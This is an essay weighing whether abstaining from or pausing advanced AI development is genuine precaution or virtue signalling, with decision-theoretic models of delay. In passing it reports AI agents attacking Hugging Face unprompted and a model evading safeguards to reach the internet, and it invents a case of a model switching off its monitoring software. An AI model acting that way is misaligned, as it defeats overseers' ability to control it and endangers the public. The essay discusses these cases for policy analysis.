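# Refusing to Build Advanced AI on Moral Grounds: Precaution or Signalling?

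## What it means to abstain from building AI

Abstaining from building AI means choosing, for a moral reason, not to build a system that one could build, or to delay building it. Researchers have resigned from AI companies for such reasons, companies have put off training new models, and campaigners and legislators have called for bans that would apply to everyone. Defenders call these refusals precaution. They argue that the systems might do grave harm, so nobody should build them until certain questions are answered. Critics see the refusals as a display of virtue that does not reduce the danger.

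Under this definition, a university that cannot afford the computer chips to train a giant model is not abstaining, nor is a company that drops a product for the commercial reason that nobody would buy it. Calling for restraint is not abstention either. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but none of them gave up any work by signing. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to slow down later rather than for an immediate slowdown.

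The moral reason in the definition is the one the abstainer gives. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said it paused work on most of its capable models in September 2026 to concentrate on safety and security, after one model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. A company might do that out of concern for the public, to protect its reputation, or both. Defenders and critics argue about which reason really motivates the abstainer, and a definition that required sincerity would decide that argument in advance.

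Most of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their most expensive and time-consuming step is pretraining. In this step, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a model develops its basic abilities from a body of data. Berkeley statistician William Fithian told the science magazine Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Further training shapes how the model behaves and increasingly equips it to act as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision.

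Some of the people who build advanced AI think that it could end in catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons for alarm. First, he wrote that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same month, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The head of Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems behave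 as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei keeps building because he thinks that not building would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known request for abstention is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts were to spend the time writing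 shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

The Future of Life Institute's request was narrower than the title of its open letter suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explains that AI research in general could continue and only the largest developers' frontier training runs would stop. As precedents, it notes that society had held back from human cloning and from altering the human germline, and that biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA before they met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the hazards.

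More than 30,000 people had signed the "pause AI" letter by September 2023. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023). No general pause followed. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed instead to political events: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. The letter may have helped to bring these about, but the fact that they came after it is only weak evidence that it did.

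Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he writes that studying them for signs of danger was like doing human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is a fair objection to a pause for laboratory research, but it has less force against the letter's other aims, since setting up a regulator or asking the public which jobs it wants machines to do doesn't require a highly capable model.

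### Kinds of abstention

What abstaining can achieve depends largely on who abstains. A worker who resigns deprives the employer of one person, whom it may replace. A company that declines to train a model removes one competitor. A state can stop every company in its territory. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), for example, described a US bill from September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A moratorium is broader still, because all the relevant parties agree to stop or governments impose a stop on all of them.

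People can favour abstention at one of these levels and reject it at another. The essayist Scott Alexander, for example, supports work towards a global pause but opposes the view that employees, companies and countries persuaded of the danger must each stop, whatever their rivals do. In 2026 he coined the label SURA for that view, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, who disagrees with him, describes Alexander's position.

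Abstentions also differ in length. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run for at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The 2023 signatories wanted a pause of at least six months. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed about ten years, which governments would enforce by having manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The American bill has no end date. The right length depends on what the abstainer is waiting for. Six weeks may be enough to tighten a company's security, but not to decide what place machines should have in human life.

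Decisions to stop also differ in what would start or end them. Someone who stops unilaterally has no assurance that anyone else will follow. A conditional pause depends on what others do, or on a stated test. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that they had studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify that the other is doing so. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence uses a test, calling for a prohibition that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the statement lacked detail on how to carry out a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

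A condition can also determine when abstention begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", then adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is a loose promise of abstention because only Anthropic can report what it believes, whereas outsiders can look for a scientific consensus, or at least argue about whether one exists.

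Finally, people who abstain differ in their reasons. The most common is danger to people. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Other reasons would remain even if the systems worked exactly as designed. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should create nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them. It said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Someone who abstains for this reason is waiting for an answer about what is worth having, or for the public to have its say. Someone could also refuse for the sake of the AI itself. If a system could suffer, or had interests that count morally, making it, copying it or switching it off might wrong it.

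These grounds for abstaining stop applying under different conditions, which is easy to miss when people with different worries sign the same petition. If a company could prove that its next model would never disobey an instruction, people who abstained for fear of losing control could return to building AI. The proof would not address doubts about whether people should hand over most of their work to machines, and people who thought the model might suffer could find its perfect obedience more troubling.

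### Two readings and three questions

On the precautionary reading, abstainers refuse to build advanced AI because of the danger. Nobody knows how the most capable systems will behave, some mistakes might be impossible to undo, and waiting gives researchers and governments a chance to learn more before they commit everyone. Abstainers don't have to be certain of disaster to hold this view, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Waiting also does harm, for example to people who need a cure that is delayed, but defenders of abstaining think this harm is smaller than the risk.

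On the signalling reading, abstention is meant to influence an audience. A rival builds the system anyway, or the same company does a little later, and meanwhile the abstainer gains admiration, new recruits, or rules that favour established firms. Critics often call this virtue signalling, a usually pejorative term for expressing a moral view in order to be thought good.

*Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), a September editorial in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, is a clear example of the charge of signalling. Amodei had just published his call for a slower pace, Musk had agreed with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that he was willing to slow down. The newspaper suspected "little more than performative virtue signalling". It thought the executives were reacting to a conversation started by a researcher's resignation rather than to any realisation of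 their own, and it doubted that high-minded sentiments would prevail with so much money at stake. AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion.

Neither consideration shows much about motive. People often come to a sincere view by following someone else's example. The investment gave executives a strong reason not to slow down, which makes action less likely, but people can mean what they say and still fail to do it. A better reason for suspicion is that speaking required so little sacrifice. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted at about the same time that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model that it would delay as a result. That complaint predates Anthropic's delay in November.

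The same editorial writers welcomed the executives' recognition of the risks and called a voluntary slowdown "desirable". Their position is consistent because the dispute conflates three questions that can have separate answers: whether abstaining is right, whether the abstainer's motive affects whether it is right, and how anyone else could find out what the motive is.

A critic who says that everyone should ignore executives' calls for restraint because the executives only want to look good needs evidence of that motive and a reason to think that a poor motive makes the proposal a bad one. Defenders can also make the mistake of judging a position by the motive behind it. If a researcher gives up a fortune to leave an AI company, her sacrifice may be good evidence that she is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that she is right about AI.

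Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the opposite approach to Business Standard, granting for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objecting to letting him and his industry set the pace. Sometimes the act itself reveals little about the motive. When OpenAI halted its plans to sell shares to the public, the journalist who wrote MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* could see the company as either taking responsibility for public safety or acting in its own interest.

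An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Ines and Tomas are engineers at two different AI companies, and each refuses to work on the next big training run. Ines, who likes to be admired, has read an internal test in which the model switched off the software that was supposed to monitor it. The result bores her, but she refuses publicly because she sees that doing so would make her famous. Nobody else knows how to run her part of the system, so the company loses three months, during which her colleagues repair the monitor. The test result gave Ines an excellent reason to refuse, though she did so for the fame.

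Suppose Tomas leads the team that looks for faults in an AI company's models. He is so worried about the danger that he cannot bear to take part, and he resigns quietly. Within a week the company replaces him with someone less careful. The training run goes ahead on time, and a fault that Tomas would have caught reaches the public. People who think it wrong to help build dangerous machines, whatever the consequences, will say that he was right to leave. But they are judging the nature of the work, so they could say the same of a man who left to impress his friends.

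Their colleagues know none of this and have only the two resignations to go on. Ines wrote eloquently about conscience in her letter, but Tomas won't explain why he resigned, so it looks to them as if he had a better offer.

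## The precautionary argument for delay

The case for delaying a training run does not depend on who makes it. Ines, who wanted to be famous, and Tomas, who could not bear to take part, could both have given the same four premises:

1. Building the system might cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. Nobody knows that the chance of this is negligible.
3. Delay would reduce the danger.
4. Delay would cost less than it saves.

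If all four premises are true, the developer should wait. For anyone who judges acts by their results, the fourth alone would be enough. The first two still matter because nobody can directly measure what a delay saves. If the possible loss is enormous, even a small reduction in its probability may be worth a great deal, which makes the fourth premise easier to believe.

### Whether the danger is real

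Sealed test environments can fail, as OpenAI's did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. This weakens the objection that, even if AI might end in catastrophe, a company need not delay training because it could test the finished model in a sealed environment and delete it if the results were bad. The attack did no irreversible harm, so it supports only half of the first premise. The claim that the harm could be irreversible rests on reasoning about more capable systems, which might copy themselves to machines outside their developer's control and resist attempts to shut them down.

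Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover" within six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz reported this in *AI #194* and thought that forecasters in general had changed their views too much that month. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

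These are all personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a probability. Druzin and colleagues point out that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it likely. These experts hold that the risk is unclear and so cannot be discounted. Uncertainty alone doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody has measured the chance that next year's smartphones will drive everyone mad, and nobody proposes to delay them. The case for worrying about AI is stronger because people can describe how the catastrophe would happen, and some early incidents fit the description.

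### Three versions of the principle

People who want to act before they know the probabilities often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments accepted a rule of this kind in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this rule has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Even if they are right about the law, a state could meet that obligation with inspections or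 licences, so the weak version leaves open whether delay is right.

The strong version of the argument puts the burden of proof on the builder, who must show that the system is safe before going ahead. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this, since it calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because it rules out anything that might cause serious harm, and both regulation and doing nothing carry that risk. He thinks the rule seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers, such as those of a new technology, and overlook others. The objection applies readily to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers the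 slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by noting that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might save many of them. A rule that requires builders to prove that building is safe should therefore also require campaigners to prove that waiting is safe, and neither group can meet that standard.

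Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution has to be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose campaigners want to guard against any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism. A permanent ban on advanced AI might fail the consistency test, because a world without it might be unable to stop an engineered pandemic. A one-year pause in the largest training runs that allowed work on medical AI to continue has a better chance of passing.

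Steel's answer stops the principle from forbidding everything, but an opponent can still use it to argue against a pause. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could plausibly have saved most of them, a year's pause also leads to catastrophe by the campaigners' own standard. The campaigners can reply that the evidence for the cures is weaker than the evidence for the danger, but both rest on forecasts about a machine that does not exist. The two sides then have to argue about how large the harms are, which the principle was meant to let them avoid.

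Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defends a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). One compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a method that decision theorists call maximin. Anyone who used it for everything would never cross a road to buy lunch. Gardiner therefore adapts a set of conditions from John Rawls and allows the rule only where all of them hold:

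- The people choosing have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they compare are realistic.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, and people who dismiss the catastrophe as science fiction are in effect disputing the fourth. The second is the most difficult, because whether it holds depends on who is choosing and how long the delay lasts. A healthy 25-year-old may care little whether medicine developed by superintelligent AI arrives in 2030 or 2033, while that difference may matter more than anything else to someone with motor neurone disease.

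Gardiner's rule also gives a company no reason to build the system in 2029 rather than 2027, because the worst outcome, extinction, is the same either way. The rule can support refusing to build until something has changed, but the case for waiting then depends on what people do in the meantime.

### What waiting buys

Economists worked out the value of waiting while considering whether to develop wild land. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but flooding it is irreversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more should count this difference in favour of waiting, even if she is not averse to risk. The benefit of keeping a choice open while one can still learn something relevant is called option value.

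In a hypothetical case, a company could build a system now with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Success would be worth 100 units and catastrophe −1,000, so the expected value of building now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If the choice were now or never, the company should build.

Suppose the company can also wait a year. Waiting reduces its expected payoff by d, but gives it a chance L of learning reliably from the year's research whether the system is safe. If the research succeeds, the company builds in the 95% of cases where the system is safe and walks away in the others, for an expected payoff of 95 before subtracting d. If the research fails, building is still worth 45 before subtracting d. Waiting is therefore worth 95L + 45(1 − L) − d, or 45 + 50L − d. This exceeds the 45 from building now only if 50L is greater than d. If L is 40%, for example, waiting is better when d is less than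 20.

If L is zero, a year's delay is not worth any loss, because nobody learns anything and the company takes the same gamble later. The extra year of ordinary life has some value, but one can subtract that from d.

The research might also make the system safer. In this example, each percentage point that engineers take off the chance of catastrophe adds 11 to the value of building, so cutting it from 5% to 3% would raise that value from 45 to 67. If the chance started at 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range, building now would be worth minus 10, and the company should not build unless it learned something encouraging.

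Learning about the risk has no value if the company would build regardless. Bostrom makes this point about a more elaborate model, in which the developer does not know how dangerous its finished system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at the start. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Very dangerous systems fail repeatedly, but a pass can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch soon after good results and hold back after bad ones, which works better than setting any fixed launch date.

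How much anyone could learn from a pause also depends on when it starts. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 pause letter was in effect that researchers would have learned almost nothing, because the models of that year were too weak to be worth studying. Bostrom goes further and expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system to experiment on. In one set of scenarios, he assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for about a year, and much more slowly after that. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

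His figures are assumptions, and the plan has an obvious weakness. Developers would have to contain a superintelligent system they had already built, when they have had trouble containing weaker ones. They would also have to stop just when launching would bring them the most money and power. They may learn less from an earlier pause, but they are more likely to manage it.

Delay could make things worse. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, leaving nobody time to adapt. Rivals might also keep developing AI in secret.

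A different doubt comes from Klotz (2026), who argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, so even an AI that shared human goals would be dangerous. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans, after about 300,000 years, already face threats of their own making. He concludes, partly from the precautionary principle, that people have a duty of caution, though he doesn't want them to abandon AI research. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if researchers used a delay to teach AI to behave as people intend. But one species that has not died out is very little evidence about what general intelligence does to those who have it, and even less about machines.

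### What waiting costs

Bostrom has advised hurrying, but his best-known work on delay supports waiting. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live around other stars if humanity spread through its part of the universe. Even on a conservative count, every second of delay forfeits roughly a hundred trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a small fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

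Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would give the most life to people who are already alive, and counts only them. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

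The threshold is startlingly high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would drop to 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount of 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses later in the paper, the same comparison gives about 44%.

Few people who want a delay want it to last for ever, so Bostrom's next model is more useful. The developer chooses when to launch, and safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives before any discounting:

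| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The top row repeats the earlier point about learning, that there is no reason to wait if waiting makes nothing safer. The longest delays come where safety improves slowly but steadily. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 19%. Another year's work would then reduce it by about two percentage points, and people would lose about as much by dying before the launch.

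That balance depends on how many people die each year, which Bostrom's model oversimplifies. He assumes a constant death rate, so to give people an average of 40 remaining years, he has one in 40 die each year. The real figure is about one in 130 (170,000 deaths a day in a population of a little over eight billion), because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the real rate in the same equation, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is more than ten years, rather than the eight months in his table. The rate would rise gradually as today's population aged, which would shorten the delay a little. Bostrom's finding that delays should usually be modest is still much less secure than it appears from his tables.

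Bostrom's other adjustments lengthen the best delay in some cases and shorten it in others. For the same 20% risk, the 3% discount lengthens it from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best plan is not to delay at all. If, in addition, people value each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years. All of these delays start when superintelligence is ready to launch, so they don't directly support a pause in 2026. When Bostrom also lets the developer control the speed of the earlier work, the best plan is often to speed it up.

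Waiting also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick have the least time to wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if a launch goes wrong, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Not all older people agree. In *full speed ahead*, the blogger Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

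Individuals may have reason to accept more danger than humanity should. *A simple model of agi deployment risk* used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, finding that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. If so, an AI company head's willingness to face the same risk as everyone else is poor evidence that the gamble is good for humanity.

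Neither calculation shows whether a particular pause would delay any cures. At 170,000 deaths a day, Anthropic's six-week delay would cause about seven million deaths only if it made superintelligence, and then the cures, arrive exactly six weeks later. Many pause proposals, including the 2023 letter, also leave room for medical research with narrower systems, which could greatly change the result. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to delay launching superintelligence for as long as 50 years, because most of them could expect to live until then.

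### Whether a pause would end

One way a pause could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that a brief moratorium hardens into a "permaban", either openly or through endless extensions. This matters for option value, which comes from keeping the choice open. If the company in the example might never be allowed to build, waiting could close off a choice too.

The calculation can include the risk that a pause never ends. Suppose waiting reduces the value by 5 and has a 40% chance of revealing whether the system is safe. If the pause does end, waiting is worth 60, compared with 45 for building now. If a permanent pause would make the system worth nothing, waiting is still better unless the chance of a permanent pause is more than about 23%.

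Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop to AI development is unlikely to become permanent. She compares people who worry that it will to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe, and asks why anyone should trust today's society to make the choice but distrust the people who come later. She also holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. If only people alive now are counted, as Bostrom does, that claim is safe only if a permanent stop is unlikely, because such a stop would deny all of them the longer lives he hopes for.

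Later the same month, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. On this account, AI progress comes from steadily improving chips and huge investment, and the investment depends on market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and investors would leave. An "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest, would probably follow, and restarting would be hard.

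That is a reason to expect a slow restart rather than no restart. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered both times. Chips would keep improving during a new AI winter, as wolajacy accepts, so any given system would become cheaper to build. But a slow restart could still do great harm. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in twenty years. Grace argues that people won't forget about AI, but that gives little reason to think they would return to it quickly.

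Work on other technologies has sometimes resumed after a halt and sometimes not. Biologists resumed their experiments with recombinant DNA under safety rules soon after the Asilomar meeting. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. Decades later it had not reopened them, although neighbouring France kept dozens running. The biologists had stopped voluntarily and wanted to go back to work. In Italy, anyone who wanted the reactors back had to persuade voters, who could buy electricity from abroad in the meantime.

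If researchers find that superintelligence can't be made safe and people never build it, the pause will have succeeded. The danger is a stop that continues after the reasons for it have gone, because an agency wants to keep its powers or no politician wants the blame for lifting it. The terms of a pause affect how likely that is. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended unless someone renewed it. Congress would have to pass a new law to end the permanent ban in the American bill. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban in place until there is a scientific consensus on safety, which might never form even if the systems were safe. A fixed end date makes a permanent stop less likely, but the pause may then end before anyone knows whether the systems are safe.

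## Waiting until the ethical questions are resolved

Some people want a pause to last until researchers or the public have answered certain ethical questions, however long that takes. A company that adopted this policy would have to know which questions it was waiting for and how it would recognise an answer.

Resolving a moral question can mean finding the true answer, getting experts to agree on one, or getting the public to accept one. It can also mean that a legislature or a court decides what people may do while they still disagree about what is right. Parliament legalised most abortions in Great Britain in 1967, and people there still argue about whether abortion is wrong. A company that had waited for that argument to end, rather than for Parliament to act, would still be waiting.

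The questions that matter most to the case for delaying AI are what goals a powerful system should serve and whether people could harm the system itself.

### Which goals to give a powerful system

Even if alignment research succeeded and AI systems did what their operators intended, someone would still have to decide what to intend. A perfectly obedient system would work as well for a secret police force as for a hospital. This leads to an argument for waiting:

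1. A powerful AI would pursue some set of goals and could reshape the world to fit them.
2. Nobody knows what those goals ought to be.
3. The more powerful the system, the more harm a small moral mistake in its goals would do, and the harder it would be to undo.
4. It is wrong to risk such a mistake when one could wait for the answer.

On this argument, nobody should build powerful AI until someone has worked out what it ought to aim for.

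The philosopher William MacAskill, who works on the ethics of the long-term future, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

A dispute about population shows how much could depend on the answer. Totalists think the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. An AI might have to choose between creating a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each and ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each. A totalist AI would create the larger population, because it has twice the total welfare (1,000 billion against 500 billion). But if the critical level is 10, each of those trillion lives counts as −9, so the AI would have made the world worse by 9,000 billion, when the smaller population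 would have made it better by 400 billion. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that getting questions like this wrong could lose nearly all the value the future might have.

We know more about ethics than the argument for waiting implies, though. Nobody needs a theory of population ethics to know that an AI shouldn't torture people for fun, or to build one that designs a malaria vaccine. The argument does apply to systems with open-ended goals and enough power to impose them on everyone.

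Waiting also leaves power with existing governments, and those that control nuclear weapons have not solved moral philosophy either. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to use great power without knowing the right goals should object to them too. A sensible reply is that governments check one another, and that voters or rivals eventually correct some of their mistakes. But then the main problem with powerful AI is that its mistakes might be permanent, and people might be able to prevent that without first discovering the right goals.

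### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity set aside a long period, which they call the long reflection, to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a grand scale, such as settling other star systems. It might take tens of thousands of years, according to a Global Priorities Institute description quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. MacAskill's reason, as described in *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020), is that earlier generations accepted things that now seem horrifying, and that people today are very probably making equally bad mistakes, which they could spread across the galaxy.

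Ord would start the long reflection only after humanity reaches "existential security", when the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its future is low, according to the review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This order makes his proposal a weaker argument for delaying AI than it first appears. He put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, so people would have to deal with AI before the reflection started. Building a safe AI first would be consistent with his view, as long as nobody used it to settle humanity's future for good. If the reflection came before AI, people would have to carry it out in a world that still has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

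The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes a difficulty that the plan has even in Ord's order. To remove almost all existential risk, people would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first. For example, an authority strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI for a thousand years would be very hard to get rid of afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the whole proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021).

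### When "until resolved" means "never"

How long a developer would have to wait depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% anti-realism.

If realists are right, there is an answer to discover, and waiting could be worthwhile. But the developer would also have to recognise the answer when someone found it, and realism offers no way to do that. If a philosopher published a sound argument for totalism, other philosophers would publish objections. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, observe that people have argued about moral theory for centuries with no sign of converging.

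If anti-realists are right, a developer who insists on finding the objectively correct goals will wait forever. An anti-realist could instead call a question resolved when people have thought about it so well that further thought or information wouldn't change their minds. But each person might reach that point without everyone reaching the same answer. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian could reflect for decades and still disagree about euthanasia.

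The disagreement might last whichever view of morality is right, because people want incompatible things. If the developer requires everyone to agree, a single stubborn person can keep the ban in place. Even a majority would be hard to get among philosophers. In the same 2020 survey, virtue ethics, deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and consequentialism each had between 30% and 40% support.

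A demand to wait for proof, unanimity or the one true moral theory amounts in practice to a permanent ban. Anyone who still wants a ban should defend it as permanent and count everything it gives up, including any cures. They can't claim the benefit of keeping the choice open, since nobody would ever get to make it.

Narrower moral questions do get settled, however. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and its opponents won without first deciding whether utilitarians or their critics were right. Their success took a very long time, but it shows that a developer could reasonably wait for agreement on a specific question, such as whether an AI should ever sentence someone to prison.

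### Conditions that people could meet

If the main worry is that a mistake would be permanent, a developer could wait until it knows how to keep mistakes correctable. It would need to be able to shut the system down or change its goals, and to prevent it from making choices that later generations couldn't reverse, such as dividing up the galaxy. MacAskill has moved towards a goal of this kind. Forethought's page on his work, *William MacAskill*, lists a January 2026 essay on "viatopia", his word for a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future.

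But a system that its owner can correct is only as good as its owner, who could be a dictator. People therefore also need a fair way to decide who controls the system and what it may do, such as a treaty or a vote that the losers can try to reverse later. Such a procedure isn't morally neutral, because someone has to decide who gets a say. Americans might vote to build a system that endangers Indonesians, and future generations can't vote. But people who disagree about what is good often agree about elections, so a fair procedure is easier to find than a shared morality.

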